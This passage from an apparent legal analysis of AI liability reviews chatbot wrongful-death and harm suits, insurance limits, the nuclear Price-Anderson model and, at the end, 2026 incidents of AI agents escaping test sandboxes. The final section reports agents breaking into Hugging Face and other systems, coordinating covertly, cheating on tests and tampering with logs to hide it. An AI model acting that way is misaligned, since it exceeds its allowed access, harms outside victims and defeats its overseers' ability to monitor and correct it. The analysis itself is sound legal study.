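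Under this reasoning, a plaintiff would still have to prove a defective component or substantial participation, so Goldman goes too far in fearing that it could make any developer strictly liable for whatever another company builds on its model. He is more persuasive about knowledge, because Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems after 2021, and Google could not yet present evidence of that.

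Google's caution in 2021 also became evidence against it in 2024. A company that had never studied its model's dangers would have been harder to accuse of knowing about them. This is the incentive not to investigate that worries Ramakrishnan, although here it came from a claim that requires actual knowledge.

#### The settlement

By September 2025 Garcia had filed a second amended complaint and was still disputing whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. She told the senators that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but she could not, because the company claimed they were trade secrets. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on confidential terms.

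The case settled without a finding of liability, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find her order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. She also did not rule on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

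Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes two main claims, defective design and failure to warn. It brings each under strict liability and also under negligence, in case a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. The complaint also alleges a violation of California's law on unfair business practices.

As a concrete example of a safer design, the Raines say OpenAI already had technology that could cut off a conversation, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that such a safeguard was technically impossible. It could still argue that ending a conversation with a suicidal person may do more harm than continuing it.

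OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The company also cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using the service for self-harm. No judge is known to have ruled on these defences.

### The suits that followed

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* described them as the possible start of a mass tort action, in which many people sue over the same product. In one suit, the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Other plaintiffs were survivors who sued over psychological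 harm.

California can assign similar suits from different counties to one judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that it did so in February 2026 for twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), prevents conflicting rulings on the same evidence dispute. The order does not address the merits of the cases, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out.

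On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the coordinated group. In one, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib say that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say the chatbot made them psychotic. No court has tested these claims.

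Some suits concern medical advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that a woman died after the chatbot designed a schedule for her to reduce her anti-seizure medicine. Her parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

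Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim called negligent undertaking. Under this rule, a company that chooses to protect someone must do so carefully, even if it had no duty to protect them. Beyond chatbot cases, victims might use the same theory against a frontier developer that publicly undertakes to guard against a danger and does so carelessly. They would normally have to show that the careless effort increased the danger or that someone relied on the effort.

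### When a user harms someone else

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were chatbot users, but the cases closest to a catastrophe involve third parties, who never agreed to any terms and could not protect themselves by no longer using the product.

#### The death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him. The complaint also alleged that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The case later joined the coordinated group.

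Soelberg's estate brought a separate suit in federal court, focused on his suicide. OpenAI asked for the federal case to wait for the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

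The two suits involve the same conversations but raise different legal issues. Soelberg's estate must answer the argument that he misused the product and was responsible for his own acts. Adams's estate faces no such argument about her conduct, but it must show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its customer.

#### An alleged stalker

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Her law firm, Edelson, also represents the Raines. Its complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with a claim of negligent entrustment. The usual example of negligent entrustment is lending a car to a driver the lender knows is drunk.

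Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn issued the order as an emergency measure, without finding that OpenAI had been careless, but it shows that a court can act against a developer before a threatened injury happens. The order was practical only because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, since a court could not lock anyone out of a model they had downloaded.

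#### School and campus shootings

That same month, families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police. That is the firm's own wording, from a page aimed partly at potential clients. The suits may depend on whether the families can prove OpenAI knew that a user would attack a school, or only that it knew a user had written alarming messages.

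A survivor of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In late September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss another woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

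A woman whose husband died in the shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October she told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Florida's action against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, after widening an investigation to consider criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The state accuses the company of negligence and of violating product liability law, according to Hooker (2026), in *State sues big tech giant claiming it hawked harmful product*. Uthmeier also wants Florida's legislature to pass a new law on chatbots and crime, but he sued without waiting for it.

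On 28 September he asked the state court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026) for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on the request is known.

Uthmeier's request is a bolder use of tort law than any of the private suits, which mainly seek compensation. California's SB 1047 would have let the state ask a court to stop a developer before a disaster, and Uthmeier is asking for something similar without such a statute.

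The ban on minors fits Uthmeier's case, which accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes. The ban on development fits less well because it would leave the existing ChatGPT in use. To obtain a temporary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Such an admission would help him prove that the danger was foreseeable, but not that developing the next model will injure anyone in Florida before the trial.

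In early December 2026 the main cases stood as follows.

| Case | Latest known step | What judges have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Settled, January 2026 | Preliminary ruling mostly for the plaintiff |
| Raine and the other coordinated California cases | Coordinated in February 2026; new suits still arriving in October | Nothing on the merits |
| Soelberg's estate | Federal case proceeding | Procedure only |
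| Jane Doe | Account locked until a hearing in May 2026 | Temporary order only |
| Tumbler Ridge families | Filed April 2026 | No known ruling |
| Florida State University victims | Arguments over dismissal, September and October 2026 | No known ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Injunction requested, September 2026 | No known ruling |

### How the defences have fared

Product liability generally covers misuse that the maker could have foreseen. It seems easy to foresee that a distressed teenager would talk to a chatbot about suicide. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards so that ChatGPT would not make "a hard moment worse". The post shows that the company recognised the danger by then, but it doesn't show what the company knew in April, when Adam died. If a user ignored warnings or deliberately got around the safeguards, a jury could reduce the damages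 without rejecting the whole claim.

**Suicide or murder as an intervening cause.** Courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. Conway dealt with the problem as a question of duty and accepted Garcia's allegation that the app had caused the death. At trial the defendants could have pointed to Sewell's diagnosed anxiety and mood disorder, or argued that he would have died even without the app. No court has yet decided what evidence would rebut that argument.

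The same problem arises when a chatbot user kills someone. OpenAI says it could not have foreseen what the Florida gunman planned. That may be a good defence if the court considers only the individual attacker. But the court could instead ask whether some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will seek help with violence, and some obviously will. The Florida rule that Conway applied favours this broader question. Even then, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the shooting.

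Suzanne Adams never accepted OpenAI's terms of service, and minors can often cancel their contracts. The terms may still help OpenAI show that a user knew a particular use was forbidden. Judges in the chatbot cases have not yet said how much that matters.

**Free speech and Section 230.** Conway's order is the only known ruling on free speech in these cases, and no ruling on Section 230 is known. The closest guide is litigation over social media. In October 2023 a California state court held that platforms such as Facebook were not products, but that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the plaintiffs' negligence claims. A federal judge in the same state then allowed product liability claims about some of the platforms' features. When Meta raised Section 230 again before trial in a case brought by a plaintiff known as K.G.M., Kuhl (2026), in *Minute Order*, said Meta was essentially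 repeating arguments the court had already decided.

A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 than Meta does, because its own system generates the text. None of these trial-court rulings binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases. If that judge follows the state court on what counts as a product, the strict liability claims could fail while the negligence claims go to trial.

### What would carry over to a catastrophe

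The product ruling would help plaintiffs most if an AI agent caused the harm by acting. If a business's agent broke into a Californian hospital's network and disabled equipment, the families of patients who died would be suing over the software's actions rather than any idea or expression. Under Conway's distinction, theirs would be more clearly a product claim than Garcia's was.

Victims of a virus made with a chatbot's instructions would have a weaker case, because the harm would come from information. They could argue that the missing safeguard was a design defect, as Garcia and the Raines did. Conway accepted that a design can be at fault even when words directly cause the harm. But a developer would answer that refusing to provide information is a choice about content, and courts might be more cautious about imposing liability for scientific information than for a character's sexual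 messages to a child.

Conway's reasoning on duty could extend to strangers in another city, because the Florida rule protects anyone whom an activity foreseeably endangers. It might even cover people harmed by the worm that escapes from a developer's internal test. She relied on the app's release to the public, but the rule applies to any "human endeavor" that creates a foreseeable risk to others.

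The claims against Google could make more money available to victims. If a small company built a dangerous agent, its customers' lawyers would seek damages from the developer of the underlying model, and perhaps from a cloud provider that had tailored its services to the agent. A provider of ordinary computing power that did not know about the danger would probably not be liable.

Garcia's lawyers knew who had used the app, when, and what it had said in the last minutes of Sewell's life. But after an epidemic, investigators might never find the person who made the virus or any record of his conversations with a chatbot, so the victims might not know which developer to sue.

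The failure-to-warn claim would also be much weaker. Garcia says she would have taken the app away from her son if she had known of the danger. A warning would not stop someone who wants to start an epidemic, and the people he infects could not act on one. The plaintiffs in the shooting cases therefore argue that the developer should have warned the police.

A duty to warn the police might prevent some attacks, but if it arose only when the company knew about a particular user, developers would have an incentive to avoid it by not monitoring conversations or by releasing their models for download. Courts could reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have detected, though that would require more surveillance of ordinary users.

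These suits also do not work as the warning shots that Weil hoped for, small accidents that reveal a much larger risk. A chatbot that deepens one person's delusions may reveal little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Other developers learn even less when settlements are confidential, because they do not find out how much the defendant paid or which precautions would have avoided the payment.

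The Florida State University cases may be more useful, because they involve a deliberate attack on strangers. If the courts hold that OpenAI had no duty to the gunman's victims, people harmed by a virus that a user made with an AI model's help would face the same obstacle in Florida. If the courts allow the cases to proceed, those people would have a precedent on duty, but would still need to prove that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model.

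## Insurance and the ability to pay, 2025–2026

A plaintiff who wins in court can collect only what the defendant or its insurer can pay. None of the laws that California, New York, Illinois and the EU adopted requires frontier developers to carry insurance, so developers and insurers decide between them how much coverage there is.

### How insurance can make a developer more careful

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of liability cover for a year. The insurer puts the chance of an accident that uses up the whole amount at 1 in 200, so it must charge at least $5 million to break even. Outside testing and better containment would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the break-even premium to $1 million. If these precautions cost $2 million, the developer saves $4 million in premiums and comes out $2 million ahead. It gets the saving immediately, even if a lawsuit seems remote.

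This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charges everyone $5 million, precautions save a developer nothing, and the developer has less reason to take them than if it were uninsured, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers limit it: making the customer pay the first part of any loss, requiring safety standards as a condition of cover, monitoring the customer's behaviour, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms.

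Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses American factories as its main example. In the 1910s, states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Much else changed in factories over those years, so insurers can't be credited with the whole decline. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, although he did the research before he joined it.

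The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Cyber insurance provides some evidence for their view. After a cyberattack, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from claims but left the customer less able to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts the point and wants disclosure laws and liability without proof of fault for catastrophes, so that insurers gain less from hiding evidence and more from preventing accidents.

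### Why catastrophic risk is hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI has not caused a catastrophe they could learn from. EconoFact notes that cyber insurers had a similar problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Trout thinks people overstate the problem of missing data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents happened about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years, and the insurers' figure proved much more accurate. Testing an AI model is also far cheaper than testing a reactor. Trout worries more about the speed of change, since a reactor runs for decades while developers replace their leading models within months. Tests can show that a model would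 help someone make a virus, but they can't show how many people will try, and an insurer needs to know both to set a price.

Correlated losses also make AI risks hard to insure. An insurer might sell $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 140. But if all the businesses use the same AI model, a flaw in it could hit all of them at once. If that happens in one year out of a hundred, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the bad one, so it needs about seventy times as much money in reserve. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes a "systemic,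 correlated, aggregated risk", according to Asianet Newsable.

Insurers may also withdraw after a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks would not lend to uninsured builders, so large construction projects stalled until the US government supported the insurance market.

### What insurers have done

Most American businesses carry a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes how insurers began to replace it with explicit exclusions.

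In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for that last category. The third, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to product liability policies and removes cover for any injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI.

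The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An AI agent that wiped a hospital's servers would do so by writing commands, so the exclusions would probably apply to agents as well as chatbots.

According to the blog Smart Insurance AI (2026), AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI claims, and Berkley proposed an "absolute" exclusion. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers increasingly file to use Verisk's forms. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, and that state-licensed insurers offered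 no replacement cover on regulated terms. The number of records doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

The exclusions mainly affect deployers. If a small contractor's AI agent shuts down a hospital's patient monitors, the contractor's insurer may owe nothing and the contractor may have little money of its own. The patients' families would then have to sue the developer of the underlying model, which is richer but further from the accident and harder to hold responsible.

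Several start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it. Much of the demand comes from young AI firms that need to reassure cautious business customers. Trout reports that insurers do not want to cover AI catastrophes.

Frontier developers have found only limited insurance. OpenAI obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Semafor, though the newspaper's sources disagreed about the figure. By then, OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times the $300 million figure.

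### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public. The shares have traded since 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

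Anthropic has already had a large claim that its insurance did not fully cover. It agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, to settle a copyright suit in which nobody was physically hurt. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, also reports that Anthropic has promised to reimburse others for some losses without limit, and that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

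A company has good legal reasons to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, so these passages don't show that a catastrophe is likely. But Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its most capable models could help malicious people pursue dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail. Such admissions make it easier to prove in court that a harm was foreseeable. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

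### The nuclear model

Congress dealt with a similar shortage of insurance in 1957. Private insurers would cover only a small part of what a reactor accident might cost, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection from liability for the rest. The Price-Anderson Act gave them that protection, and in 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065. After an accident at a large commercial reactor, compensation would come from successive layers of funding.

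1. **Compulsory private cover.** The operator must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. It buys this from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that combines the capacity of many insurance companies.
2. **An industry pool.** If that runs out, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion.
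3. **A cap.** The two layers, with a small surcharge, come to about $16 billion. Nobody in the industry owes victims more than that.
4. **Government backing.** Above the cap, Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation, including public money, but no payment is automatic. In the act's early years the government itself guaranteed $500 million, which the industry pool later replaced.

The insurance pays even if the reactor's designer or builder was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. In a serious enough accident, operators also give up their main defences, and victims don't have to prove negligence.

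The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 remains the most serious test of this system. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer, and the industry pool has never paid anything. The act's record is therefore weak evidence of how it would work in a catastrophe.

Insurance may matter more for its effect on safety. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents, and Trout credits them with a good part of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. A federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

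### Proposals to copy it for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed that legislatures assign clear liability for AI catastrophes and make developers insure against them, with government support for strictly uninsurable risks. He did not expect insurance to replace regulation.

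In his later work, Trout favors a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by the developers it covers, over the captives that large companies such as Google and Microsoft already use. A captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and it is not independent enough to make the parent change its behavior. In a mutual, every member would share the cost of another's accident, so each would want the others inspected. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. American insurers already have some protection from antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a competitor.

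If developers do not do this voluntarily, Trout wants the government to require catastrophe cover and push insurers into a joint pool to provide it. He would limit the requirement to catastrophes, because a broader one would lead insurers to focus on routine claims. That limit seems right, since ordinary markets already offer some protection against routine harm.

Some parts of the nuclear model would be hard to apply to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much insurance each kind of incident needs. It is easy to identify a reactor that has melted down, but an epidemic might leave no sign that the person who made the pathogen used AI. Reactor operators also need a licence, which gives the government an easy way to check their insurance. The new state laws on frontier AI require no licence, and a foreign developer could publish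 a model's weights without buying any insurance.

The industry pool would also have far fewer members. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the $15 billion that the nuclear industry can raise from 95 reactors. The richest could afford this, but a catastrophe might scare customers and investors away from all five just when the payments fell due.

#### Is a cap a subsidy?

The main objection to Price-Anderson is that the cap makes the public bear part of the industry's risk for free. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. With liability capped at $16 billion, the developer and its insurers together expect to pay $16 million. The public bears the other $984 million, and any safeguard that costs more than $16 million would cost the developer and its insurers more than it saves them.

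Defenders of the cap can answer that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, and that victims are better off with a guaranteed $16 billion than with an unlimited claim against a company with no assets. That is a good argument for a developer worth $5 billion, but the cap benefits richer developers more. If a developer could pay $130 billion, victims could lose up to $114 billion in compensation under the cap, and the developer would have much less reason to be careful.

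A legislature could avoid this by copying only part of the act. It could require a fixed amount of insurance, perhaps with an industry pool on top, and leave each developer liable for the rest. Insurers would still know the most they could owe, since their policies would have limits. Developers would not get the certainty about liability that persuaded companies to build reactors, but they are already building frontier models without it.

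### How far the money would go

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, among companies that are not banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June 2026. The table compares Anthropic's cash with OpenAI's reported insurance cover, with the nuclear scheme, and with the roughly $10 billion that Weil gave as the usual upper limit of an insurance policy.

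| Harm | $300m: OpenAI's reported cover | $10bn: largest usual policy | $16bn: nuclear scheme | $131bn: Anthropic's funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (SB 1047's threshold for damage) | 60% | All | All | All |
| $1 billion (threshold in the 2025–2026 state laws) | 30% | All | All | All |
| $10 billion (NotPetya cyberattack, 2017) | 3% | All | All | All |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | 1% | 1.6% | 13% |
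| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | 0.002% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The richest developers can pay for harm at the thresholds legislatures have chosen without any insurance, so their victims' main difficulty would be winning the case. The developers' inability to pay becomes the main obstacle when damages are somewhere above $100 billion. No developer or insurer could pay more than a tiny share of the damages from an engineered pandemic.

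Anthropic also has more cash than victims could collect. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, nearly seven times its funds, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic expects to pay for the computing out of future revenue, which a catastrophe could destroy. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could compete with the victims for its remaining money.

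Anthropic's wealth does give it more incentive to be careful. A developer with only $50 billion to lose has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard against a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, because its own expected loss is only $50 million. The safeguard becomes worth buying once the owners stand to lose more than $200 billion, and Anthropic's business is almost certainly worth more than that. But much of this value is in its shares, whose price would collapse after a catastrophe. The prospect of that loss can deter the company, but the lost value couldn't be used to compensate victims.

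Compulsory insurance would therefore make the most difference for developers with capable models and little cash. A start-up with $2 billion could cause as much harm as Anthropic but would have far less to lose. Such a company might be unable to afford the premium, and would then have to make its model safer or keep it off the market.

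## AI agents that broke into outside systems and the gap they showed in the law, July to October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's computers, much like the worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' example. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. The known harm was to computers and data, not to anyone's health, and it was unclear who, if anyone, owed the victims compensation.

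### The incidents

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their safeguards and ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside world was through another company's software. According to the law firm alert *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the agents found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. They were looking for data that would raise their test scores.

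METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. Its president, Chris Painter, later testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

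Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, ten days after the break-in, OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million of computing resources to build cyber defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report. Hugging Face is not known to have sued or received any payment.

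More incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light over the following weeks. The agents had attacked the software library RubyGems in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. They had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

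After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. It announced the findings at the end of July, and by 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

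CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. None of these victims is known to have claimed or received compensation.

### Hacking law and the missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that, under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have wanted them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider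 a charge under the act as it stands.

The result would probably be different if OpenAI's staff had done the same thing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, because the employee's intent counts as the company's. No court has decided whether anything about an AI agent can count as intent.

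Cohen and colleagues see a way around this. One part of the act covers a person who enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company that switches off safeguards and leaves its hacking agents a route to the internet is arguably reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have entered the computer intentionally, which may be impossible to prove.

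Their two precedents are limited in the same way, because Morris and Porsche both meant to send their code into other people's machines, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a Georgia court allowed a suit over a remote update from Porsche that had unintentionally damaged a car.

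Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this changes after several break-ins, because a developer can then no longer say it did not know what its agents might do. That would greatly help a negligence claim. It would help a hacking charge less, because a developer can know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers.

Kajunju's argument could also discourage developers from looking for past incidents. Anthropic learned of its break-ins by reviewing old records, and two of the victims might never have found out otherwise. If each discovery made a later incident easier to prosecute, a cautious company lawyer might advise against the next review. Cohen and colleagues give developers better advice, which is to record every decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and why, since a documented risk analysis can be an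 effective defence to an accusation of recklessness.

Victims can also sue for compensation under the act, but only if someone violated it, so they face the same problem. This matters to a company like Hugging Face because its main expenses were probably for investigating the break-in and restoring data, which the act counts as losses.

### Would a negligence claim work?

Negligence law does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

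**Duty.** A company that runs thousands of hacking agents puts anyone those agents can reach at risk. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune, and could argue that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of agents organising themselves through a message board. Hugging Face would describe the danger more generally, as models trained to hack escaping and hacking someone. Hugging Face would probably have the better argument, because OpenAI had no reason to build a sandbox unless it foresaw roughly that danger.

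**Breach.** Under Judge Hand's formula, the jury would compare the risk with the burden of removing the outside link or watching it more closely. If OpenAI replied that the tests could not run without the link, it would still have to explain why nobody stopped agents that were exchanging tens of thousands of messages. Showing that competitors made similar mistakes would not help it much. In 1932 Hand held tug owners liable for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

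**Causation** is unusually easy to show. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke in, and METR has counted them. The maker of the flawed software might share the blame, in which case Hugging Face could sue it as well as OpenAI.

Hugging Face's claim may fail on **damage**, because negligence law often does not compensate losses that are only financial. As far as is known, the agents injured nobody and destroyed no equipment, but Hugging Face lost staff time and probably paid investigators. It could argue that tampering with its servers damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

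Hugging Face may therefore be unable to recover its losses. Hacking law covers them but requires an intent that perhaps no human had. The company could sue for negligence without proving that intent, but negligence law may not cover its losses.

### Product liability and dangerous activities

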